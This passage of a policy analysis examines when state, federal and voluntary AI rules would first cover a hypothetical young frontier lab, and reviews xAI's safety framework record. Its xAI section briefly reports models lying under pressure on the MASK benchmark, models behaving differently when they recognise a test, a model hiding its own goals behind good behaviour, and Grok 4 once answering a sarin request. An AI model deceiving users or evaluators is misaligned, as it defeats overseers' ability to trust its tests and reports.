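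A test of past spending therefore lags too. The lab would come under the rules on 28 October, eight weeks after training starts, when the run is two-thirds finished. That is still a month before its staff begin to use the model and four months before the public can. Under SB 53's revenue test, the lab enters the upper tier 26 months later.

Michigan's HB 4668, a bill that is not close to passing, uses spending thresholds rather than a FLOP threshold. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, it covers developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on compute for all their models over the previous 12 months. CSIS suggests that the $5 million threshold was set low to cover DeepSeek-R1, which supposedly cost only $6 million, and that the $100 million threshold may be meant to account for the hundreds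 of experiments behind such a model.

The Michigan test would also cover the example lab on 28 October, or on about 26 November if only finished models count. It could also cover companies that the FLOP thresholds miss. At $3.60 per chip-hour, the two main stages of training Beam would have cost Reflection about $40 million, which is above the $5 million threshold. Whether Reflection also passed $100 million depends on how much of its remaining rent went into training. The test would not cover Mirendil, which spent less than $10 million on computing for its first model.

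A test based on **committed spending** need not lag. Suppose a law covered any company that had spent, or had signed contracts to spend, $100 million on AI development in the current calendar year. The example lab's chips will cost about $211 million between the start of the run and the end of December, so it would meet the test when it signs the contract on 1 June 2027, three months before training begins.

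A commitment test would also cover companies that rent chips only to serve customers, unless it excluded them or added a second condition, such as a plan to exceed 10^26 FLOP. With that condition, the example lab would come under the rules on 1 August, when it sets the size of its training run. ARI's test couldn't cover the lab that early even if it counted commitments, because its first condition is that training has begun.

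### Federal proposals

Under Anthropic's federal proposal of June 2026, the government would require independent tests and could block dangerous releases. The proposal applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The Next Web expects this to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta.

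The "or" lets a company with no customers qualify by spending. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", but WIRED thought a handful could. Reflection's rent suggests that WIRED is right, if Reflection also trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

OpenAI's blueprint, published the same month, would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress copied the definitions in those laws along with the duties, young labs would have the same exemption nationwide. ARI notes that Google also has a federal blueprint.

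The first bipartisan draft in Congress would have been worse at catching young labs than the state laws are. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year to count as a frontier developer at all, and more than $500 million to count as a large one. The example lab would therefore have no duties as a frontier developer until 1 January 2029, ten months after its release.

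For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. A lab without revenue could thus be freed from even the light duties the states now impose on it.

Obernolte and Trahan changed the tests within two months. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among its original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets no minimum revenue for a frontier developer. A large frontier developer must have had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. The test applies on the first day of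 every month, so there is no long wait for a calendar year to end. A company that meets the test then has 90 days to publish a framework, or until a year after enactment if that is later.

The example lab would take longer to meet the spending half of this test. If sales start at release and stay steady through 2028, its revenue passes $50 million in May 2028. Renting 20,000 chips continuously costs about $630 million a year, so with salaries and data the lab might reach $1 billion of development spending by about March 2029. Its framework would be due around June 2029, about seven months earlier than under the state laws but well over a year after the release.

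The FRONTIER Act's fines are stricter for young labs than those in the state laws. They run up to $1 million per violation and apply to every frontier developer, including one that has never sold anything. The act also requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been hurt. Only very large developers, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending over 36 months, would need continuing assessments by a licensed outside body. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about burdening start-ups, since the most expensive duty falls on the companies best able to pay.

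If each test were in force in time, the example lab would meet them on these dates:

| Test | Date |
|---|---|
| $100 million of committed spending in the current year | 1 June 2027 |
| SB 53 before it had a revenue test | 1 September 2027 |
| ARI | About 28 October 2027 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | About 28 October 2027 |
| SB 53 with a $100 million revenue test | 1 January 2029 |
| Great American AI Act draft, lower tier | 1 January 2029 |
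| FRONTIER Act, large developer | About March 2029 |
| Anthropic | During 2029 or on 1 January 2030, depending on how it counts revenue |
| SB 53 as passed, upper tier | 1 January 2030 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, $1 billion a year | Not with its first $1 billion |

### Splitting companies and relabelling costs

A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, because American law already has ways to treat connected companies as one in bankruptcy, labour and banking cases. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an artificial split would be obvious. This second argument is weaker for a young lab that regulators have never heard of.

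Clear definitions would help more. In a separate draft statute, Ball defines control to include owning 25 per cent of a company's voting interests. This would settle many of the doubtful cases that the state laws leave open, but a start-up that sells 30 per cent of its votes to a rich investor would have to add that investor's spending to its own.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate seems to contain a mistake. It covers companies that control each other, or share an owner, "through an intermediary", but omits direct control. Read literally, it would leave out the simplest case, a lab that a large company owns directly. A court might read the clause more sensibly, and Congress could fix it by adding two words.

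A lab can also use accounting to stay under a spending threshold. If it buys chips instead of renting them, its accounts spread the cost over several years. Ball's draft counts spending when ordinary accounting rules recognise it, so much of that cost would count late. The draft also counts only costs "predominantly attributable" to frontier research and development, which might let a lab leave out a data centre used slightly more than half the time to serve customers. The FRONTIER Act avoids the delay by counting all amounts paid or incurred, however the company books them.

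The timing of spending can matter as much as labels. If the example lab started its $150 million run on 15 November, about $81 million would fall in the first calendar year and $69 million in the second. The run would therefore stay below a $100 million threshold applied to each calendar year, but exceed the same threshold applied to any 12-month period.

A supplier might also give a lab discounted chips in exchange for shares, so that the lab spends little cash. A law could account for this by valuing chip-hours at the market price, but an official would then need to know how many chip-hours the lab used, which is close to measuring compute again.

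### Designation by an official

Designation lets an official apply the rules to a particular company or model that falls below the usual thresholds. The European Commission can do this for models, but none of the three US state laws gives an official a similar power.

The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general rewrite the definition of a large developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The committee's July analysis suggests that the new definition might use a company's "monetary resources", which could cover a lab with a billion dollars and no sales.

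However, if the attorney general found that poorer developers, or those significantly behind the frontier, might create a substantial catastrophic risk, he could only send the legislature a proposal. CSIS compares his power with the EU's and suggests that Michigan adopt something similar in place of its $5 million test. The comparison overstates the similarity, because the attorney general would have redefined a whole class of companies rather than singling out one company. Although the example lab is rich, it might still have escaped by arguing, as it might to the European Commission, that its model is significantly behind the frontier.

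Lawmakers removed the power in September 2025, which left only yearly recommendations from California's Department of Technology. The department may propose new figures for compute or revenue, or tests based on what models can do, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them, so it could release companies from the rules but not add any. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. Maldonado also wants a capability-based definition, written by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such a definition could follow the technology better than a fixed number, but it would apply too late to cover a lab's first training run.

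A designation power aimed at young labs would have to rely on evidence that exists earlier, such as money raised, chips rented and the planned size of a run. Suppose an official could designate any company with a contract for enough chips to reach 10^26 FLOP within six months, after giving it 30 days to object. If the official learned of the example lab's contract on 1 June 2027 and notified it immediately, the lab's duties could begin in early July, eight weeks before the run.

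Official designation would also make the law less predictable. Investors couldn't be sure which rules a new company would face, and an official could use the power to favour one lab over another. Written criteria, published reasons and a quick appeal would reduce those dangers. A commitment test is more predictable because a lab can apply it to its own contracts, but an official can respond to cases that the test's drafters did not foresee. Both approaches require someone to tell the authority about the contract.

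## Voluntary commitments and federal testing before release

A lab can take on safety duties before any law imposes them. The best-known example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. xAI signed about three and a half months before it switched on the cluster that trained Grok 3. xAI's record is the best evidence of what such a promise achieves at a company growing that fast.

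### The Seoul commitments

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company has to set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, explain which safeguards will keep the risks below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model crosses one. In the extreme case, signatories promise not to develop or deploy the model. They also promise to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training".

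As written, the commitments apply earlier than the main duties in the state laws. If the example lab signed, it could have to assess risks before its run begins on 1 September 2027. But the phrase "as appropriate" leaves the timing to the company, and a signatory doesn't have to tell any government that a run is about to start. The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a lab that trails the leaders could sign and still treat its own model as exempt.

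The commitments do not apply to a lab founded after May 2024 unless it signs them. Even then it has no clear deadline, because the only date in the text passed in February 2025. Four companies have joined since the Seoul summit: Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. The UK government last added names to its official page (2024) on 7 February 2025, just before the French summit.

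The latest full count is from December 2025, when *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed 20 signatories and 12 published frameworks. METR's March edition (2025) had already listed twelve, including xAI's draft, so no further company had published one in nine months. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

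Few young labs are on either list:

| Lab | Signed | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | No |
| Magic | After May 2024 | Yes |
| Reflection AI | No | None known |
| Thinking Machines Lab | No | None known |
| Recursive Superintelligence | No | None known |
| Discovery Loop | No | None known |
| Mirendil | No | None known |

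Inflection signed the voluntary commitments two months after Microsoft had hired away most of its staff, which may be why no framework followed. Among the labs that haven't signed, Reflection published a technical report on Beam. It is unclear whether Thinking Machines Lab and Mirendil published safety results with their first models. Recursive and Discovery Loop aren't known to have released a model, so they have had little reason to publish a model card.

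Magic's example suggests that a small company can write a framework early. Its policy contains seven of the nine elements that METR looks for, including conditions for halting development. Magic managed this partly by postponing the hardest work, which is developing detailed tests for dangerous abilities. It committed to doing that before it deploys a frontier coding model.

### xAI's promise and its models

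xAI published an eight-page draft on 10 February 2025, as the French summit opened. In it, xAI (2025) named several tests of biological and hacking skills but left the limits open. For practical virology, for example, the limit was "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI also wrote that its plans for loss of control were not yet fully developed, and that it expected the framework to apply only to "future models not currently in development".

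That wording left out Grok 3, which xAI released a week later. The company had promised a framework, built a data centre and trained its first model above 10^26 FLOP before it published even a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that month that most of the original signatories, including xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

xAI planned to update the draft within three months, which made the new version due on 10 May. It missed that date, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July it released Grok 4, still without a final framework. Fortune (2025) noted that xAI had also published no safety report on the model, although leading labs usually do.

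Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called this reckless. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to suggest the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Both may have been right, since a company can run tests without publishing them, but outsiders had no way to tell.

The final framework arrived on 20 August 2025, fifteen months after Seoul and 102 days after xAI's own deadline. In this document, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for releasing a model:

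- The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- The model lies in fewer than half of the cases in a test called MASK.

MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure. In one case, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model's answer differs from the one it gives as an ordinary assistant, it has lied.

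About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI justified the release by saying that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The framework makes no exception for either reason. The Information reported the breach after Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, pointed it out.

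| Date | Framework | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | xAI signs the Seoul commitments | |
| September 2024 | | Colossus comes online, and xAI trains Grok 3 on it |
| 10 February 2025 | Draft for future models | |
| February 2025 | | xAI releases Grok 3 |
| 10 May 2025 | xAI misses its own deadline | |
| July 2025 | | xAI releases Grok 4 |
| 20 August 2025 | Final framework with two numerical limits | |
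| Late August 2025 | | xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1, above one of the limits |
| 30 December 2025 | New version for California's law | |
| 30 June 2026 | New version based on the EU Code of Practice | |

### How good the framework was

Independent reviewers have rated xAI's safety framework poorly. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk that matters most, a model that pursues its own goals while behaving well enough for people to trust it. Such a model could score perfectly on MASK. The limit is also looser than it sounds, because MASK counts evasive answers as neither honest nor lies. Grok 2, for instance, lied in 63 per cent of cases and was honest in only 14 per cent.

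xAI concedes part of this. It writes in the framework that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test, and that realistic tests are hard to build for everyone in the industry. It also maintains that its models don't show high levels of worrying tendencies in real use, and that running Grok in public on X lets anyone spot problems. That is a reasonable way to notice rudeness or flattery, but a poor way to notice help with a biological weapon, which a user would ask for in private. When Stein-Perlman reposted the critique a week later, xAI had not replied.

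The protections against misuse also looked weak in practice. About a week after xAI said it had installed them, Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 still complied with a request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent, though it later refused. The first version of Grok 4's model card listed the UK's AI Security Institute as an outside tester of the model's hacking skills. Within two days xAI had removed the name without explanation but kept the claim that outside tests had found those skills to be below a human professional's.

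In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI a D for its safety framework and an F overall, ranking it seventh of nine companies. The seven outside experts who did the grading credited xAI with some useful analysis of threats, but found that it had given nobody defined authority to act on the results and that no board or auditor checked them. One called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Anthropic's framework got the best grade, a B-, and no company scored above C+ overall. A year earlier, the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had advised xAI to bring its draft framework up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

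The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the version that xAI published on 30 June.

### Whether it constrained anything

The draft seems to have constrained nothing. It excluded the models xAI was already building, and xAI later adopted only one of its example limits, the one for MASK, after six months. Stein-Perlman notes that Grok 4 scored well above the draft's example figures on hacking tests. The August framework had no limit for those tests. xAI also weakened some promises. In the draft, it wrote that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat. By August, it wrote only that it "may" do so if it decided this was warranted.

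Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, eight contain conditions for halting a model's development and nine specify when or how often the company will run tests. The August version of xAI's framework included neither, a gap that matters more for a young lab. Even if xAI had finished the framework before training Grok 3, it would have affected the model's release but hardly affected the training run.

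The earlier framework did have one useful effect. It contained a numerical limit, so Stein-Perlman, a blogger outside the company, could compare that limit with a model card and catch xAI breaking its own rule. The June 2026 version (xAI, 2026) gives no numerical limits, so nobody outside the company can repeat that check. The new version is better in other ways, because xAI now covers manipulation as a separate risk, plans for attacks by state-sponsored hackers, and says it will continue *developing* a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

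xAI's fifteen months are weak evidence about how long a small company needs to write a framework. The final document is only about nine pages long, with much of the text carried over from the draft, and xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days during the same period. Writing down a policy probably takes a few people a few weeks, particularly since METR offers an example framework for companies that haven't reached the frontier yet. Choosing meaningful limits and building the tests behind them takes longer, but a lab can do that work while it prepares its first run.

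xAI was much more punctual when a law set the date. xAI (2025) revised the framework on 30 December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53, two days before the law took effect. The June 2026 version came about a month before the European Commission could start enforcing the rules on systemic-risk models. Both revisions were easier than the first version, because xAI already had a text to work from. Still, a company that missed its own deadline by more than three months was on time for California's.

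If the example lab signed the Seoul commitments the day it was founded and moved at xAI's pace, it would have a draft safety framework on 26 September 2027, almost four weeks into its first training run. The final version would appear on 4 April 2028, five weeks after the model's release.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. Some of them now base that decision partly on what competitors do. An established company could therefore cite a new lab without a framework as a reason to relax its own commitments.

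### Federal testing by agreement

Governments can test a model themselves if the developer lets them. In the United States, this is the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

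A voluntary testing agreement could begin before a lab trains anything, but testers need a working model, so in practice they arrive late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use. It also said it has no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. If one of the best-resourced labs works this way, a lab with forty employees is unlikely to invite testers in earlier.

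President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 extended the voluntary approach. It asks companies to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to thirty days before public release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank. The order also sets up a voluntary clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share software vulnerabilities. It states that it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the president couldn't have created one by order, because the order cites no statute that would allow it and the courts would quickly block the attempt.

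### The licensing argument

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but it ended all public access until 1 July. Export controls rest on separate legislation, so the government could force a model off the market even though, according to Just Security, it has no licensing law.

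OpenAI seems to have learned from this. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and publicly said that the government had requested the limit. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank concludes that the programme is voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, as does Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

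The argument is convincing when applied to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had a finished model, wanted to sell it, and waited twelve days for permission because it had just seen the government act against a competitor. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified, but objects to the secrecy and to the lack of rules that a company could read or a court could apply.

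Others object to how selective the system is. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it arbitrary and after the fact, and suggests that the administration's long feud with Anthropic explains it better than safety does. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a series of interventions that target individual companies and follow no stated rule. The administration reportedly finished its framework for the thirty-day reviews in early August but declined to publish it, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information.

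For a young lab, the federal system does not work like licensing. A licensing law requires everyone who wants to release a covered model to apply, including companies the regulator has never heard of. Under the federal system, officials phone companies they already know. The Center for American Progress lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as American frontier developers. A lab that isn't on such a list can release its model without asking anyone, and officials would learn about it from the launch.

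Even if officials knew about the example lab and invited it to take part, a full thirty-day review before the release on 1 March 2028 would begin on 31 January. By then, training would have been over for two months, and staff would have been using the model for nearly that long. If officials define a covered model by comparison with the most advanced ones, the lab could also decline by arguing that its model isn't covered.

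### The reported exemption for open models

FutureSearch reports that in August 2026 the White House finalised an exemption from these security reviews for American open-weight models. No published official text confirms this, so it is best treated as a single report. The exemption may be part of the unpublished framework, in which case only the government and the companies involved would know its wording and any conditions.

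If the report is right, the exemption matters to Reflection, though probably not for Beam. Beam scored 30 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, sixteen points behind the best open model, so it would hardly count as one of the most advanced models anyway. The larger model planned for early 2027 is a better candidate for review, and the exemption would let Reflection release it without being reviewed.

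An exemption like this would be hard to defend on safety grounds. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because the model ran on computers that the company controlled or could cut off. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a review before release is the government's last chance to stop a dangerous open model. The argument for the exemption is economic and strategic, since the strongest open models are Chinese and the government wants American ones to compete with them. The example lab could use the exemption by publishing its weights on 1 March 2028 instead of selling access.

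### What would make the example lab join

Business customers often request a SOC 2 Type II evaluation, an outside audit of security controls, and xAI cites one in its June 2026 framework. A government customer could ask for much more. In May 2026, Reflection signed an agreement with the Department of Energy that covers 17 national laboratories, as well as agreements to work on Pentagon networks. Either department could make safety tests a condition of such work, but there is no public evidence that either did. The example lab will have no customers until its model is finished, so customer demands would come too late to affect its first training run.

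Investors could ask for safety commitments before training begins, since the lab raises its billion dollars five months earlier, but so far they don't seem to have done so. Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion without signing the Seoul commitments, even though one of its backers, Nvidia, has signed them. Thinking Machines Lab and Mirendil have also each raised more than a billion dollars without signing. Investors may have asked for safety measures in private contracts, but there is no public record of it.

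**Compute contracts** offer similar leverage. The example lab signs its contract on 1 June 2027 and can't train without it, so the supplier could require the lab to publish a framework before providing any chips. Amazon has signed the Seoul commitments and has its own framework, but it rents computing to Recursive, which hasn't signed and, as far as anyone knows, hasn't published a framework. A supplier that required one might lose the customer to a rival that didn't, so suppliers are unlikely to do this unless several act together or a law requires it.

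Government pressure has the best evidence behind it. OpenAI delayed a major product within two weeks of the action against Anthropic, and xAI revised its framework just in time for California's law. CAISI can also offer a small lab testers who draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that the lab couldn't get by hiring. An official who read about the example lab's funding in April 2027 could propose an agreement four months before the run. But no federal rule requires anyone to look for such a lab, and the lab has no duty to respond.

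## Notice to government before training begins

For about a year, the US government required some companies to report frontier training runs before they began. Executive Order 14110, which the White House issued on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting the reports from companies that were developing a powerful general-purpose model or had shown that they intended to. The reports had to cover ongoing and planned training, the security of the training process and the model weights, and the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model.

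Until Commerce set its own conditions, the reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry to make sure it can supply the country's defence. Commerce therefore had to justify the reports as a study of the defence industry. It wanted to know whether models were safe and secure enough for military suppliers to use, and whether the government should encourage companies to build more of them.

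### The quarterly reports Commerce proposed

Commerce began by sending a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as building such models or planning to. It had answers by September, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. It doesn't seem to have published any results, or even the number of companies that replied, so the survey is poor evidence of how useful such reports are. The survey also couldn't reach companies that officials hadn't heard of.

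In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have put the burden on the company instead. The draft, printed in the Federal Register (2024), works as follows:

- Every 15 January, April, July and October, a company emails the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations that it plans for the next six months.
- The bureau sends questions on the topics in the executive order, and the company has 30 days to answer.
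- The company has 14 days to complete an incomplete filing, and 7 days to answer follow-up questions.
- A company with nothing more to report confirms this for seven quarters and can then stop.

The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if it covered all 15. It described them all as well-resourced technology companies and certified that the rule would have no significant impact on small businesses. Under the standard it cited, a small business can have up to 1,500 employees and $47 million in revenue, so the example lab, with forty employees and no revenue, qualifies.

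In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) similarly assumed that frontier runs would soon cost billions and be out of reach for any start-up. That may still prove true of the largest runs, but not of runs near 10^26 FLOP.

The quarterly timetable suits an established company, which always has some large run planned and would file every time. It fits the example lab badly, because the lab makes its decision on 1 August 2027 and starts its run on 1 September, both between the July and October deadlines. If the lab could honestly say on 15 July that it had no plan for a run above the threshold, its first report would be due on 15 October, when the run was already half finished. The bureau could reply, probably rightly, that a lab with a contract for 20,000 chips must have had a plan in July, but the lab would decide whether to file.

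The bureau took public comments until 11 October 2024, asking in particular about the timetable, the thresholds and the safest way to store the reports. It never published a reply because the rule never became final. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) made an early criticism in *AI Model Registries*, published that same month. They argue that quarterly filings would put constant administrative pressure on labs and reveal little that less frequent ones would miss, and they prefer two updates a year. That may be enough for big companies, but it would leave a longer gap between deadlines for a newcomer.

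President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. A further order that month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review all agency actions taken under the old one. Commerce never adopted the proposed rule, and no formal notice withdrawing it is publicly known. A later president could try the same route if Congress keeps periodically renewing the relevant powers.

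### California's vetoed duties

A month before the federal proposal was due to close for comments, California's legislature had already sent the governor a bill with much heavier duties before training. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. Before starting to train one, a developer had to:

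- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled
- write a safety and security protocol with testing procedures and the conditions for a shutdown
- put senior staff in charge of following the protocol
- publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general, who could ask for the full text

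The bill would have covered the example lab's training run at $3.60 per chip-hour. At $2.00, the run would have cost less than $100 million, so the bill would have imposed no duties on the lab.

The bill didn't make the developer wait for an answer or set a number of days between sending the protocol and starting the run, so the lab could have sent it on the morning of 1 September. The protocol also didn't have to give the run's size or start date. This made it a weak form of notice, but the bill would have made the lab prepare its safeguards before it trained anything, which is more valuable than notice.

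SB 1047 also covered internal use. The example lab would have had to test its model before staff began using it on 1 December 2027, and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days. Under current laws, it does not have to send any state such a document until 2030.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he questioned whether a law should depend on a model's cost and size rather than its actual risks, and warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. This objection is strong against a law that covers only large models, but weaker against duties that apply before training, when the planned size is one of the few facts available. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but drops the duties before training.

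### Registries

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes a third approach, in which developers would register large models by confidentially telling the government about their size, training methods, data and known capabilities. Developers would not have to pass any test, but deploying an unregistered model, or buying services from one, would be illegal.

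*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes requiring business customers to check that a model is registered, just as employers already have to check that a new employee may work in the country. Thousands of companies would then help to enforce the rule, and foreign developers would have to register to reach the market. The government could also quickly stop the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

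None of this works on a lab without customers. Hadfield's proposal applies to developers who seek to deploy a model, and it leaves open whether a business should have to check a model's registration if it uses the model only internally. The example lab could wait to register until just before 1 March 2028. A lab that used its model only for its own research might never register.

McKernon and colleagues considered registration during development and decided against it for now. They argue that early information is less reliable because a lab can't yet report a model's capabilities or the compute it will use for fine-tuning. Labs also build many versions that they never release. GPT-3, for example, was originally a family of eight models.

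They find that companies in other industries register products before those products can harm the public: new drugs before trials on people, pesticides before manufacture, and nuclear facilities from the design stage. But they accept that a model can cause harm before release, if someone steals it or developers lose control of it during tests. Their principle therefore seems to favour an earlier date than the one they chose. They do want governments to see into development eventually, once officials have the staff and the labs cooperate.

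### What should trigger a notice

A rule for young labs needs a trigger that occurs before the run and that the lab can't easily postpone.

| Trigger | Date for the example lab | Days before the run |
|---|---|---|
| A contract for enough chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in six months | 1 June 2027 | 92 |
| A decision to train above 10^26 FLOP | 1 August 2027 | 31 |
| Possession of a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Unclear | Unclear |

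The lab's intention is the most relevant fact, but managers could leave the official decision until the day before the run.

A contract has a date, and a second party knows about it. But using contracts to trigger notice would make too many labs file, including some that stay below the threshold. At an effective speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, about 6,300 chips can reach 10^26 FLOP in six months. Reflection used 10,500 chips for Beam's reinforcement learning, so it would probably have had to file, even though Beam stayed far below 10^26 FLOP. The extra filings seem tolerable if each is a single page.

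The cluster threshold, taken from the 2024 draft rule, is based on the chips' theoretical peak speed, so 20,000 chips cross it only if each has a peak above 5 × 10^15 operations per second. Recent chips exceed that speed in faster, less precise arithmetic but not in 16-bit arithmetic, and the draft doesn't specify which applies. It is also doubtful whether a lab that rents chips "possesses" the cluster.

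A rule could combine the two better triggers. The lab would file a short note within a week of signing a large contract, giving a rough range for the size of its biggest planned run. It would then file a fuller notice once it had decided on the run, at least 30 days before starting.

A lab's plans will change after it gives notice. McKernon and colleagues suggest that a developer should have to register a new version in full when it exceeds the old one by about 20 per cent in size, compute or data. The same margin would work for planned compute. If the example lab raised its plan from 1.5 × 10^26 to more than 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, it would send an amended notice. Smaller changes could wait for a regular update. A lab that cancelled its run would send a one-line notice.

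### Notice, waiting and approval

Proposals for advance notice often conflate three rules that differ in when a lab may start training. A notice-only rule requires the lab to tell the authority about the run but lets it start on the day it planned. A waiting period also requires the lab to wait a fixed number of days after giving notice, after which it may start if it has heard nothing. An approval rule bars the lab from starting until the authority approves the run.

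| Rule | Earliest start if the example lab files on 1 August 2027 |
|---|---|
| Notice alone | 1 September, as planned |
| Waiting period of 30 days | 1 September, as planned |
| Waiting period of 90 days | 30 October |
| Approval | Whenever the authority agrees |

The EU's two-week rule and the 2024 draft rule require only notice. Belfield imagines a gradual move from notice to approval. A company would at first report its planned runs, later submit a structured argument that each run is acceptably safe, and eventually need the regulator's permission, as it would for a rocket launch or some dangerous biological experiments. Belfield thinks the assessment would add little work because companies already assess risks when they plan a run. This is plausible for Anthropic or Google, but doubtful for a lab that has no safety framework yet.

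**Merger review** is the best-known American waiting period. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies that plan a large merger must notify two federal agencies and then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer to shareholders. If the agencies ask for more information (a "second request"), the companies can't merge until they have answered and, in most cases, another 30 days have passed. To block the merger, the agencies have to ask a court.

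Merging companies already sell products, so officials can ask them, their customers and their rivals what the merger would do. Before a training run, officials can consult only the company and its plan. Officials can also sue to break up a harmful merger they missed, whereas nobody can take back stolen weights. And merging companies keep earning money while they wait. The example lab's chips cost $1.73 million a day, so leaving them idle from 1 September to 30 October would cost about $102 million. In practice the lab would use the chips for experiments or sign its contract later, but the delay would still be expensive.

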